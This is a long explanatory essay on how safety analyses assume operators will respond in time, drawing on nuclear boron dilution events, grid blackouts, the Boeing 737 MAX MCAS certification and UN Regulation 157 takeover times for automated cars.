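Safety reports typically assumed that unborated water would enter through the makeup system, which normally tops up the coolant, and that operators could stop the dilution by shutting that system off. Hagen's 1982 *Evaluation of Events involving Unplanned Boron Dilutions in Nuclear Power Plants* compared these assumptions with 26 unplanned dilutions of reactor coolant reported since 1969. It found that 81% of them did not happen as the safety reports described, and that human error caused 21 of the 26.

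Several of the dilutions happened because maintenance had opened a path that does not exist in a running plant. At Point Beach in 1979, workers had cut sections out of two steam generator tubes and left one end of each unplugged. When the crew filled the outer side of the steam generator, water leaked into the reactor circuit. They stopped filling, but siphoning kept the leak going for another hour. That hour counts as part of the interval between the operators' action and its effect. An analyst who assumed the water came through a makeup valve would have estimated that interval in seconds.

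In other cases the cue was missing. At Surry in 1975, a flow controller lost power for a moment and switched to manual with its valve fully open. The light that would have shown the change had burned out, and the dilution went on for four days until routine chemical sampling revealed it. The incoming water contained some boron, so the reactor would have stayed shut down however long the dilution lasted. At Millstone's second unit in 1978, staff believed that a valve was locked closed when it was locked three-quarters of a turn open. The coolant was diluted on three consecutive days, and on two of them a planned dilution masked the unplanned one.

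Hagen found that the operators had enough time in all 26 recorded dilution events. This is evidence in their favour, but most of the dilutions were slow or started from a large margin, so they barely tested how fast the crews could respond. Even if all the events counted as equivalent trials, 26 successes would fall short of the 29 needed to claim a failure rate below one in ten. The safety reports claimed that operators would have sufficient time, and Hagen concluded that experience showed this to be "usually or conditionally true".

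### Why the NRC ordered no new alarms

Under Generic Issue 22, NRC staff noted that outage jobs such as decontaminating steam generators speed up dilution by reducing the volume of coolant, and that many plants had no positive means of detecting a dilution in cold shutdown. The staff considered requiring an instrument that would either alert the operators early or stop the dilution automatically.

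To decide whether it was worth the money, the staff needed to know how often a dilution would continue to criticality. No recorded dilution had, so they ranked the events by how much margin was left at the end and extrapolated the trend to zero margin. This gave 0.67 expected events in 337 reactor-years, or about one every 11 years across the 43 plants then operating. They then assumed, "based purely on judgment", that operators responding to neutron alarms would diagnose the problem and prevent criticality 90% of the time, which cut the estimated frequency by a factor of ten.

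This one figure covered both full and drained systems, although the illustrative case shows how differently the two can behave. None of the recorded events had come close enough to criticality to set off the neutron alarms, so there was no record of how crews responded to those alarms.

However, the assumption probably did not decide the outcome. The staff estimated that the cheapest instruments would cost $2.2 million and spare the public 27.1 man-rem (the combined dose to everyone exposed), or about $81,000 per man-rem. If the staff had assumed that operators would never succeed, the estimated benefit would have been ten times larger, but the cost would still have been about $8,100 per man-rem. The estimate of the harm mattered more. The staff expected that a core that went critical would level off at about 3% of full power, too little to damage sound fuel. They expected a significant release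 only if the reactor's lid was off.

That 3% came from preliminary calculations. Henninger and Woodruff later calculated a brief peak of nearly 20% of normal power. They too found that the first surge would end by itself because the heated water would begin to circulate and draw more heavily borated coolant into the core. If the dilution continued, a third surge could approach 5,000 megawatts, but only after almost four hours. They thought it extremely unlikely that operators would let the accident go that far.

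One staff division recommended dropping the issue, but another objected and won permission to pursue it. The second division's work led to Generic Letter 85-05, published as the NRC's *Inadvertent Boron Dilution Events* (1985). It required no backfit, so operating plants did not have to add equipment. The staff had analysed a typical plant from each manufacturer and concluded that any power surge should limit itself. A few plants might slightly exceed a pressure limit in the residual heat removal system, but the staff did not think this would endanger the public.

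The letter was much less reassuring about the operators. Many plants lacked a distinct dilution alarm and relied on devices such as an audible neutron counter, and some plants' operating rules did not prohibit staff from taking the alarms out of service. The NRC did not consider it prudent to assume that operators without a positive alarm would recognize and stop a dilution within a set time. It also warned that it would regard an unmitigated dilution as a serious breakdown in a company's control of its plant. The agency had not shown that the crew would respond in time, so the case for leaving the older plants alone rested on the harm being tolerable if the crew was late.

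Plants still seeking a licence had to meet the 15-minute criterion. The NRC's staff later considered relaxing it because the public risk was so small, but the NRC dropped the idea and called an inadvertent criticality "an unacceptable state under any circumstances". That position is hard to reconcile with tolerating missing alarms at older plants, except on grounds of cost. Keeping a criterion for a new design is much cheaper than refitting 43 existing plants.

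Reports of dilution became rarer afterwards. Cronenberg (2000), in *Summary of Boron Dilution Issues and Regulatory Actions*, attributes the decline to the NRC's notices to plants, better training and tighter administrative controls. Khericha (2011), in *A Scoping Study*, found only four actual dilutions reported between 2000 and 2010, but plants must report a dilution only if it breaks a rule or meets another reporting criterion.

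Khericha's risk model puts the frequency of criticality from dilution at about 2 in 10 million per reactor-year, a thousand times lower than the NRC's estimate of 2 in 10,000. Fewer dilutions might explain part of the gap. The model also uses standard error probabilities for most operator actions, and Khericha's study does not include the physical analysis needed to determine which dilutions would reach criticality. Neither estimate includes a calculation of how many minutes a crew would have in a drained plant.

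### When the next failure does not wait

By convention, operators of a US power grid have up to 30 minutes after losing a major line to rearrange flows so that the grid could survive another loss. This limit makes sense only if the grid is stable after the first loss, because otherwise the next failure could come before the operators finish.

On the hot afternoon of 8 September 2011, a 500-kilovolt line in Arizona tripped. About 11 minutes later, all of San Diego had lost power, in an outage that affected some 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico. A joint inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation found that the system should have been able to withstand the loss of that line. When the line tripped, its power shifted to lower-voltage networks to the north. Two overloaded transformers there disconnected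 automatically in less than 40 seconds, which pushed the power onto still weaker routes.

The operators' studies had not adequately covered this state because they left out or simplified neighbouring networks and lower-voltage equipment, and did not fully reflect that day's combination of high demand and limited local generation. As a result, operators were relying on a 30-minute convention when the grid would collapse in 11 minutes, and they had less than 40 seconds to prevent the first transformer trips. The time required to respond was also in doubt. The line's operator expected to reconnect it within minutes, but the electrical angle between its two ends had grown too large to reconnect it that quickly.

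The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 involved a similar mismatch, though it is less clearly a case of an omitted state. Voltage rose too high, and generators disconnected to prevent damage, which raised it further. The expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, found that the grid collapsed about 27 seconds after the first large loss of generation. In Spain, operators manually connected the equipment that lowers voltage, and many wind and solar plants did not adjust their output to counter the rise.

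The slowest crews in Beare and colleagues' trials took most of a minute to respond to a turbine trip, so manual switching would probably have been too slow once the cascade began. The operators' better opportunity to act was in the minutes before, when they were damping oscillations on the grid, and some of their measures also raised the voltage. Whether they had enough time depends on which earlier reading should have counted as the cue.

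### How operating states drop out

Shutdown is easy to leave out because, as Khericha notes, accident analysis has generally concentrated on reactors at power. A condition can also go unanalysed when the boundary between two operating states is unclear. One plant's safety analysis credited an automatic system with stopping a dilution during hot standby. During three start-ups in 2002 and 2003, staff blocked that system while the reactor was still in hot standby and they were withdrawing the first control rods. The operating rules had not made clear when a start-up begins.

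Maintenance can disable the alarm that would prompt operators to act. In 2002, workers at another plant took an instrument panel out of service during refuelling, which disabled a neutron alarm and one of the two trains of dilution protection. The operators took about four and a half hours to notice. At Palo Verde in 2008, dilution alarms repeatedly went off when no dilution was happening. After each false alarm, the channel could not warn of a real dilution until it was reset by hand, but operators treated the alarms as a nuisance and left the channels without a reset for long periods.

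Having less coolant in the system shortens the available time and can also invalidate the formula used to calculate it. In 1978 the crew at Calvert Cliffs drained the coolant to about 12 inches above the bottom of a main pipe for an inspection. Stagnant water in the pipes then mixed slowly with the water in the vessel, and the boron concentration fell from 1,720 to 1,660 ppm. The change was small, but a calculation that assumes thorough mixing cannot predict when such water will reach the core.

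Equipment can change without anyone revising the analysis. In April 2008, Millstone Unit 2 spent about six hours in refuelling with three charging pumps able to inject water, although its operating rules on boron dilution prohibited this. Staff had taken one pump out of service to comply, but its tag gave too little guidance, and a later rearrangement for electrical work made all three available. If all three had pumped unborated water, each at the same rate, the crew would have had two-thirds as much time to respond as with two pumps.

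Generic Issue 22 investigated omitted operating states but covered only shutdown and refuelling, as the NRC pointed out when it opened Generic Issue 185 for the period after a small coolant leak. Steam from the core can then condense in the steam generators as water without boron, and Cronenberg describes how restarting a coolant pump could push that water into the core. The operator's own recovery action would start the dilution, and the water would arrive as a slug instead of mixing gradually. The reactor owners' group therefore advised plants to restrict pump restarts until the water had mixed.

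External conditions are harder to track because someone else controls them. A plant can lock its own valves and measure its own boron, but the hour available to operators at Prairie Island depended partly on a river's level. In 2011, San Diego's grid operators could not have used a study that left out a neighbour's transformers to predict that those transformers would disconnect in less than 40 seconds.

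## What did the Boeing 737 MAX certification assume about pilots?

In its safety analysis of the 737 MAX, Boeing considered the failure that later brought down two airplanes and concluded that pilots would stop it in time. The analysis left out the other warnings pilots would face when the failure occurred.

### What MCAS did

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is software that can push the airplane's nose down while the pilots are flying by hand. It moves the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing on the tail whose angle determines whether the nose tends to rise or drop. Pilots adjust, or trim, the same surface so they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column. Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too high, the wing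 stalls and loses lift.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes MCAS as Boeing originally delivered it. The system activated when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were fully retracted and a sensor reported an angle of attack above a threshold that varied with speed. It then moved the stabilizer to lower the nose, and moved it back once the reported angle fell below the threshold.

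Pilots could interrupt or reverse the movement with trim switches on their control wheels. But if the sensor still reported a high angle, MCAS commanded another nose-down movement 5 seconds after they used the switches. Repeating the command makes sense if the airplane is close to a stall, but a broken sensor might keep reporting a high angle, in which case each correction by the pilots would only start another 5-second wait. The crew could end the cycle by using two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric trim, but would then have to trim by hand.

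One broken angle-of-attack sensor was enough to activate MCAS. The airplane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic majority staff. Angle-of-attack sensors sit exposed near the nose, and the committee cites a news organization's count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which ground equipment, birds or other hazards damaged them on US airplanes.

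### Four assumptions and four seconds

Boeing told the NTSB that it had relied on assumptions drawn from guidance by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US airplanes. The NTSB lists four:

- Pilots readily recognize an uncommanded movement and can counteract it by using the flight controls in the normal way, without a specific procedure.
- Counteracting it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
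- The pilot acts immediately to reduce the force needed on the controls, by re-trimming or by changing the airplane's configuration or flight condition.
- The crew follows the procedures it has memorized in training to eliminate or mitigate the failure.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models. They were consistent with two federal regulations on flight controls and with the FAA's flight test guide. The guide assumed that pilots would immediately trim away any forces left after a failure, so such forces "are not considered to exist for any significant duration".

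The four assumptions contain no numbers, but the House Committee reports that Boeing expected pilots to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation within 4 seconds. Boeing expected them to treat it as a runaway stabilizer, a familiar failure in which the trim motor keeps running. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, a trade body, discusses the guidance behind the 4-second figure. FAA guidance for test flights allows at least 1 second to recognize a malfunction and another 1 to 3 seconds to react, depending on the phase of flight. Adding the 1-second minimum for recognition to the longest reaction time gives 4 seconds.

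Those seconds were instructions to test pilots, who have to delay their response on purpose because they know which malfunction is coming. A successful test shows that the airplane can tolerate a 4-second delay, not that an airline pilot on an ordinary flight will act within 4 seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that examined the certification in 2019, found that manufacturers nonetheless seemed to use the guidance as a design assumption about correct pilot response. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than 1 second.

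The panel found no studies that supported the FAA's times, and several that suggested pilots take longer. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer to recognize and respond to abnormal events, even when they expected them. FAA studies of general aviation pilots found delays of many seconds, and sometimes minutes.

### From a response time to a hazard rating

Manufacturers rate each possible system failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Boeing rated uncommanded MCAS operation in the normal range of flight as "major", even when MCAS moved the stabilizer as far as it could. This rating meant the failure would be rare and might reduce control or redundancy, or add to the crew's workload. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes the 4-second pilot response as one of the factors behind the rating.

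Boeing gave the NTSB three reasons for it. Pilots would notice the stabilizer moving from the turning trim wheel, the changing flight path or the heavier control column. They could return to level flight with the column alone or with trim. If the movement was continuous, they would recognize it as a runaway stabilizer and follow that procedure.

Two of these reasons did not fit the failure well. MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts rather than continuously, stopping when the pilots trimmed and starting again later. The column was also less effective than Boeing had concluded. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that after two MCAS activations that the pilot did not counter, the column became "too heavy" for a pilot to move.

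The rating determined how much protection the design needed. Boeing had to verify, and show the FAA, that every system supporting MCAS met the numerical and other safety requirements for a major hazard. According to the House Committee, the hazard was not rated severe enough to require redundancy, such as a second angle-of-attack sensor. A catastrophic rating would have made the single sensor very hard to defend. Under FAA guidance for smaller airplanes, which the committee quotes, no single component's failure should have catastrophic results.

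The assumed response time therefore affected the number of sensors as well as the crew's expected workload. Boeing could rely on one sensor because it expected pilots to deal with the consequences of a failure, but this design made pilots more likely to face those consequences.

In March 2016, Boeing decided to extend MCAS to lower speeds. The NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a motion simulator and left the rating unchanged, but Aviation Week reports that Boeing did not rerun its safety assessments for the updated software. Both may be true if Boeing repeated the preliminary simulator evaluation but not the full analysis.

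### What the simulator left out

Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabilizer at the same rate and for as long as MCAS would. The trim wheel turned, the column grew heavier and the nose dropped. Boeing told the NTSB that the test was meant to examine how pilots responded to the movement, regardless of its cause.

When a false angle-of-attack reading caused the stabilizer to move, it also activated the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the left and right instruments show different airspeeds and altitudes. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabilizer movement but none of these other effects, and the stabilizer trim safety report that the NTSB reviewed did not include them either.

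With these extra warnings, the crew needs more time because it must work out which problem to deal with first, as operators do during an alarm flood in a control room. The warnings also suggest conflicting actions, since a stall warning normally calls for lowering the nose, while a crew fighting MCAS needs to raise it. The stabilizer still moves as fast as it did in Boeing's test, so the crew gets no extra time to sort this out.

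In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, another engineer answered a similar question by writing, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately if the reading was faulty. At a meeting that month, participants discussed a false high reading and noted that other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react. They saw no need to redesign MCAS because they judged its effect "small in comparison" with those reactions.

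### What the crews did

The NTSB compared Boeing's assumptions with flight recorder data from three flights. Two were consecutive flights of the same Lion Air airplane, with different crews. The second, flight 610, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The third flight, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

| | Response to first nose-down movement | Cutout switches | Outcome |
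|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's assumption | Recognize and counteract it at once | Used as part of the trained procedure | Pilots keep control |
| Earlier Lion Air flight | Counteracted with electric trim | Used after several movements, reversed once, then used again | Landed |
| Lion Air 610 | Counteracted with electric trim | No use reported | Crashed |
| Ethiopian 302 | Partly counteracted, about 12 seconds after it began | Used after the second movement, later reversed | Crashed |

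The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight came closest to the assumed response, but only after MCAS had activated several times. The captain used the cutout switches, returned them to normal, and used them again when the problem reappeared almost immediately. The crew worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, altitude disagreement and runaway stabilizer, and flew the rest of the way on manual trim with the stick shaker still active.

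On flight 610, the first officer asked air traffic control for the airplane's altitude and speed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for 10 seconds, and it did so again about 5 seconds after the crew trimmed the airplane back. The crew extended the flaps for almost 2 minutes, then retracted them. In the next 6 minutes, MCAS moved the stabilizer more than 20 times, or on average at least once every 18 seconds. The crew counteracted each movement, but only partly for the last few.

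These pilots might well have passed a test that measured only how they reacted to one movement. They kept responding but didn't find the action that would end the cycle, so they had to succeed every time. If a crew had an independent 5% chance of failing in each round (an invented figure), the chance of at least one failure in 20 rounds would be 64%. Yet Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that its engineers and test pilots had considered repeated activation during development and judged it no worse than a single activation.

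The recorded timing is clearest for the Ethiopian flight. The first automatic movement lasted 9 seconds, and the captain began to trim against it about 3 seconds after it stopped, or about 12 seconds after it started. That is three times the reported assumption. He may have pulled on the column sooner, so this doesn't show when he noticed the problem. But Boeing's third assumption was that pilots would act immediately to reduce the control forces, and trimming was the obvious way to do that.

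After MCAS moved the stabilizer a second time, this crew discussed the cutout switches, and the recorder data indicate that they used them. This stopped MCAS but left the airplane trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling back on the control column. According to Aviation Week, aerodynamic loads made the manual trim wheel hard to turn, and the crew reconnected the electric trim to raise the nose. They made two brief trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again and the airplane began to pitch down.

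The crew had therefore taken the action the analysis relied on, but it no longer had the assumed effect. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had issued an emergency directive telling pilots to leave the switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. Following that instruction would have kept MCAS off, but the crew would still have had to trim the airplane with a wheel that was hard to turn.

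The NTSB left analysis of the pilots' actions to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators and drew on their preliminary reports. It concluded that the crews responded differently on all three flights and that none of the responses matched Boeing's assumptions. Three flights are too few to show how often airline crews would respond in time, but they do show that not every trained crew could be expected to respond as Boeing assumed.

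### The test pilot who took more than 10 seconds

Boeing had seen a slow response long before the crashes. The House Committee found an email of 1 November 2012 in which a Boeing engineer described recent simulator sessions. Two company pilots had faced a runaway stabilizer during a wind-up turn, which the pilot steadily tightens. One, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about 4 seconds. The other took more than 10 seconds to use the cutout switch and found the condition "catastrophic".

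The engineer asked whether training would make pilots fast enough to justify rating the failure hazardous, or whether Boeing should rate it catastrophic because some pilots would not recognize it in time. Aviation Week reports that the faster pilot said the question needed more analysis.

Six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018 repeated the finding. According to them, a typical reaction time was about 4 seconds, which was fast enough in that maneuver, but a crew that took more than 10 seconds to react could not stop the airplane from gaining too much speed. Boeing told the committee that it could find no record of sharing any of them with the FAA. Michael Teal, the MAX's former chief project engineer, said he learned of the 10-second result only while preparing for his committee interview.

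The test does not directly contradict the "major" rating, because Boeing applied that rating to the normal range of flight and rated the failure hazardous in the wind-up turn. The sessions also took place before Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. Two pilots are far too few to estimate how often a response would be late.

Even so, the slow pilot should have raised doubts about relying on a typical time. Suppose the median is 4 seconds and the times are log-normal. With the NRC's default log standard deviation of 0.28, about one crew in 2,000 would take more than 10 seconds. Beare and colleagues' simulator results imply values between 0.7 and 1.3 for the reactor faults that crews recognized fastest, and with those values, between 10% and 24% of crews would take that long. Pilots may vary less than reactor crews, but Boeing would have needed to test many more of them to find out.

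### Were the standards followed?

The defense of Boeing and the FAA is that the company followed the rules. Aviation Week reports that the 4-second assumption and the related requirements followed accepted FAA certification standards. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA office reviewed the certification of MCAS. In a draft report that the agency never finalized, the office identified gaps in the information Boeing had supplied but no failure to comply. Boeing told the House committee that its experts had considered repeated activation caused by a faulty sensor and expected crews to manage it with "well-understood piloting techniques and procedures". The FAA cited its emergency directive as evidence that it had acted immediately after the first accident.

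The NTSB accepted that the assumptions were consistent with the guidance but disagreed about what the guidance allowed. A manufacturer is allowed to assume that pilots will respond appropriately partly because it has shown that its systems and warnings minimize crew errors. Federal rules also require the analysis to consider the warning cues the crew will receive. Boeing had not evaluated all the alerts that could accompany the failure, so it had not shown that pilots would know which procedure to prioritize.

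This objection is stronger than the complaint that Boeing chose an optimistic number, because it concerns a condition that must hold before any such number can be used. The NTSB also blamed the FAA's guidance for giving manufacturers no clear direction on multiple alerts, so the same gap could exist in the safety assessments of other airplanes. The House committee took two crashes of a compliant airplane in less than five months as proof that the regulatory system needed repair.

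### The seven recommendations

The NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations, numbered A-19-10 to A-19-16, in a letter dated 26 September 2019 and asked for a response within 90 days (NTSB, 2019). The available accounts of the follow-up end in February 2024 and do not give the NTSB's formal status for any of the seven, so their status in 2026 is unclear.

NTSB recommendation A-19-10 called for Boeing to reconsider its 737 MAX safety assessments with all possible alerts included, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary. Boeing redesigned MCAS. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), an independent panel's review, found the new version compliant and safe enough for the airplane to return to service, with a one-time session in a full flight simulator for pilots. However, the majority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found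 that during recertification Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

**Clearer alerts (A-19-15 and A-19-16).** The FAA was to develop design standards for tools that show crews which failure matters most, then require those tools on transport airplanes. The advisory board wanted Boeing to give the airspeed disagreement alert an appropriate priority, but did not make this a condition for returning the MAX to service. The item was still open in November 2020, awaiting a commitment from Boeing. In their review for the FAA, *Human Factors Information and Processes*, Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024) still listed the management of changing faults as a research gap.

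The NTSB asked for the same reassessment of every other US-certified transport airplane (A-19-11) and for the FAA to alert foreign regulators (A-19-12). Congress addressed part of this in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Section 115 directs the FAA to write rules requiring companies that modify an airliner to assess each significant change using realistic pilot response times. This covers future changes, but the NTSB had also wanted manufacturers to revisit completed assessments. European regulators published guidance on human factors in hazard assessments in 2022, though this does not show that the FAA had alerted them.

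In recommendations A-19-13 and A-19-14, the NTSB asked the FAA to develop methods for validating assumptions about pilot response, then build those methods into its regulations and guidance. Section 119 of the Act would go further by barring the FAA from certifying a new or modified airliner with 30 or more seats unless the manufacturer has used realistic response times, supported by test data, analysis or another technical method. The ban takes effect only after the FAA issues regulations following an expert review, and the head of the FAA decides which regulations are necessary.

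In August 2022, the FAA promised to evaluate its rules, policy and standards on how people interact with aircraft systems (FAA, 2022). That December, it published draft guidance on system safety for comment. In May 2023, GAMA still found no guidance on how to validate the assumptions about people in a hazard assessment. It recommended that industry develop a method using representative pilots and realistic conditions, including surprise. In 2024, Cardosi and colleagues listed the assessment of manufacturers' response-time assumptions as another research gap.

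The Act also requires those assumptions to reflect the scientific consensus on realistic pilot response times. A standard figure may be hard to reconcile with that requirement. Cardosi and colleagues found that more specific results, such as a response time in seconds for a given situation, apply less well to other situations. Even if 10 seconds replaced 4, a manufacturer would still need to find out how long pilots take to respond on its own airplane, with every alert that the failure triggers active.

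## Why do people respond later when they supervise automation?

The pilots in the 737 MAX crashes were already flying by hand when the failure occurred. Someone who supervises an automatic system has not been doing the work themselves, so they may be looking elsewhere, may not know what has just happened, and may not have done the job by hand for months. Each of these adds to the time they need to respond.

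### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew mainly on process plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job partly because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are bad at watching something that rarely goes wrong, and that automation deprives them of the practice and up-to-date knowledge of the plant's state that they need to take over.

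If engineers installed a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Operators also get the least practice with systems that seldom need intervention. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the largest investment in training. Safety analyses, however, usually treat high reliability as a reason to worry less about the operator.

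### Where the delay comes from

Attention falls when nothing happens. Norman Mackworth measured this for the Royal Air Force, which wanted to know why radar operators missed targets late in a watch. In his 1948 experiment, people watched a pointer that moved around a blank dial one step a second, and reported when it occasionally jumped two steps. They missed roughly 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and roughly 25% in the second. A missed cue can delay a response far more than a slow reaction does, because the operator can't begin to respond until another cue arrives.

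Letting people do something else may help them stay alert. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) cites a study by Miller and colleagues in which 27% of people supervising an automated car showed drowsiness, compared with 6% of those who watched videos or read on a tablet.

People trust automation more as it proves reliable, and they check it less as their trust grows. Psychologists call this automation complacency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, lists evidence of it from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. Checking less is reasonable, since nearly every check of a reliable system finds nothing wrong,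 but it leaves the supervisor unprepared when the system does fail.

Complacency and Mackworth's effect both lead to missed cues, but they have different causes. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had participants do two flying tasks by hand while automation monitored simulated engines. Participants whose automation had constant reliability missed far more of its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring the engines was their only task, participants caught nearly all the failures. The competing tasks had drawn their attention away, so a rest break would not have solved the problem.

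A supervisor who has looked away also loses track of the situation. Researchers usually divide situational awareness into three levels, which are perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. The Department for Transport describes an experiment by Lu and colleagues in which people watched traffic videos and then reproduced the positions of the cars. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this well and 20 seconds or more to judge the other cars' relative speeds, which is much longer than a driver needs to grab the wheel.

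Skills also fade over months or years. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand flying were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of the airplane's position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. This suggests that much of the loss is in diagnosis, which a timed test of hand movements would not detect.

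The remedies also differ. A loud alarm can bring back a driver's attention within a second or so, but the driver still has to find out how fast the car behind is approaching, and an alarm can't restore a lost skill.

### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

Researchers have measured these delays most often in driving. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. The 2023 text allows up to 130 km/h, provided that a car going faster than 60 km/h can change lanes by itself during an automatic stop. Under Britain's planned legal framework, the person in the driving seat need not watch the road while such a system is active, but must be ready to take over.

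The system must issue a takeover request as soon as it detects an unexpected event or a failure. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it without the driver's help. The request combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and must become more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car starts what the regulation calls a minimum risk maneuver, stopping with its hazard lights on. Normally it must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting this maneuver.

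The 10 seconds is therefore a minimum wait before the car begins to stop. A separate clause requires the request to leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition to manual driving, but gives no figure. At 130 km/h, a car that holds its speed for the 10 seconds covers 361 metres. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the regulation's target maximum for an ordinary automatic stop, takes another 163 metres. The total distance from request to standstill is about 520 metres, compared with about 200 at 60 km/h.

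Some events leave much less time. A load that has fallen from a truck 150 metres ahead is about 4 seconds away at 130 km/h. The United Nations rules require the system, rather than the driver, to handle such events. It must keep driving during the takeover request, and brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. If the car or the automated system has a severe failure, the automatic stop may begin at once. The system may then be unable to meet all the regulation's requirements, and the regulation requires only that it aim to hand over safely.

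The car must also check that someone is available to take over. It has to treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. It then warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. With the 10-second wait added, nearly a minute can pass between the last detected sign that the driver is available and the start of the stop. At 130 km/h the car would travel about 2 kilometres in that time, so it needs to be able to drive safely without the driver.

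### What 97 drivers did

In a study published by the Department for Transport in January 2025, the Lacuna Agency, University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University tested how people respond to requests to take over driving. They recruited 97 people for driving simulators at the two universities. Each person made eight short automated trips, six while doing something else and two with nothing to do. After 2 to 4 minutes, a beep and a visual alert signalled the participant to take over.

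The researchers used two motorway scenarios. In one, the car was approaching roadworks at 68 mph, so the driver needed to slow down. In the other, it was moving at 37 mph in congestion that then cleared, so the driver needed to speed up. The researchers gave participants up to 30 seconds, told them to take control as soon as they felt "ready and safe to do so", and did not mention the 10-second rule.

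| Activity | Mean takeover time, UCL | Mean takeover time, Loughborough | Fully stopped the activity, UCL | Fully stopped the activity, Loughborough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, congestion | 3.1 s | 3.2 s | – | – |
| None, roadworks | 3.1 s | 3.6 s | – | – |
| Drinking water | 3.1 s | 3.9 s | 88% | 88% |
| Eating mock popcorn | 4.0 s | 4.6 s | 81% | 79% |
| Film on a phone in a cradle | 4.3 s | 4.6 s | 16% | 44% |
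| Magazine | 4.3 s | 4.5 s | 90% | 96% |
| Word search or sudoku | 4.4 s | 4.7 s | 80% | 83% |
| Tetris on a handheld phone | 4.6 s | 5.3 s | 12% | 83% |

The means are all well below 10 seconds, but individual times ranged from 0.7 to 24.4 seconds. The slowest response came from someone who had been reading a magazine, and a car at 68 mph covers about 740 metres in that time. A few people took as long as 15 seconds even when they had nothing else to do.

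For drivers using a handheld phone, the means and standard deviations imply a log standard deviation of about 0.6 at both sites, more than twice the NRC's default for control-room actions. If takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, about 6% of takeovers at UCL and 9% at Loughborough would take longer than 10 seconds, compared with 3% or fewer when the driver had nothing to do. These percentages are estimates from a fitted curve, and the recorded times often clustered around two or three values, so the true shares could be different.

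Many phone users started driving with the film or game still running, especially at UCL, and some tried again to switch it off while driving. The researchers conclude that this made takeovers quicker with phone activities, but their measurements don't show quicker takeovers. The handheld phone had the longest mean takeover time at both sites, and takeovers from the film on the cradled phone were about as slow as those from the magazine. UN rules require the car to suspend whatever is playing on its own screens when it issues a takeover request, but this doesn't stop what is playing on a phone.

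It is hard to say whether the slow drivers were unable to respond within 10 seconds or saw no reason to hurry. The instructions invited them to take their time, and some may have been looking around carefully, as a safe driver should. On a real road, the alert would also have become more insistent after 4 seconds. Other features of the study probably made people respond faster than they would in everyday driving. They knew a request was coming, and they had been in the automated car for only a few minutes, so boredom or months of trouble-free driving had little chance to slow them down.

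### Touching the wheel is not yet driving

Researchers usually measure takeover time until the driver first touches the wheel or pedals. At Loughborough, the measurement ended when the participant said "Ready to drive" and a researcher handed over control. A driver can reach either point without knowing what to do next.

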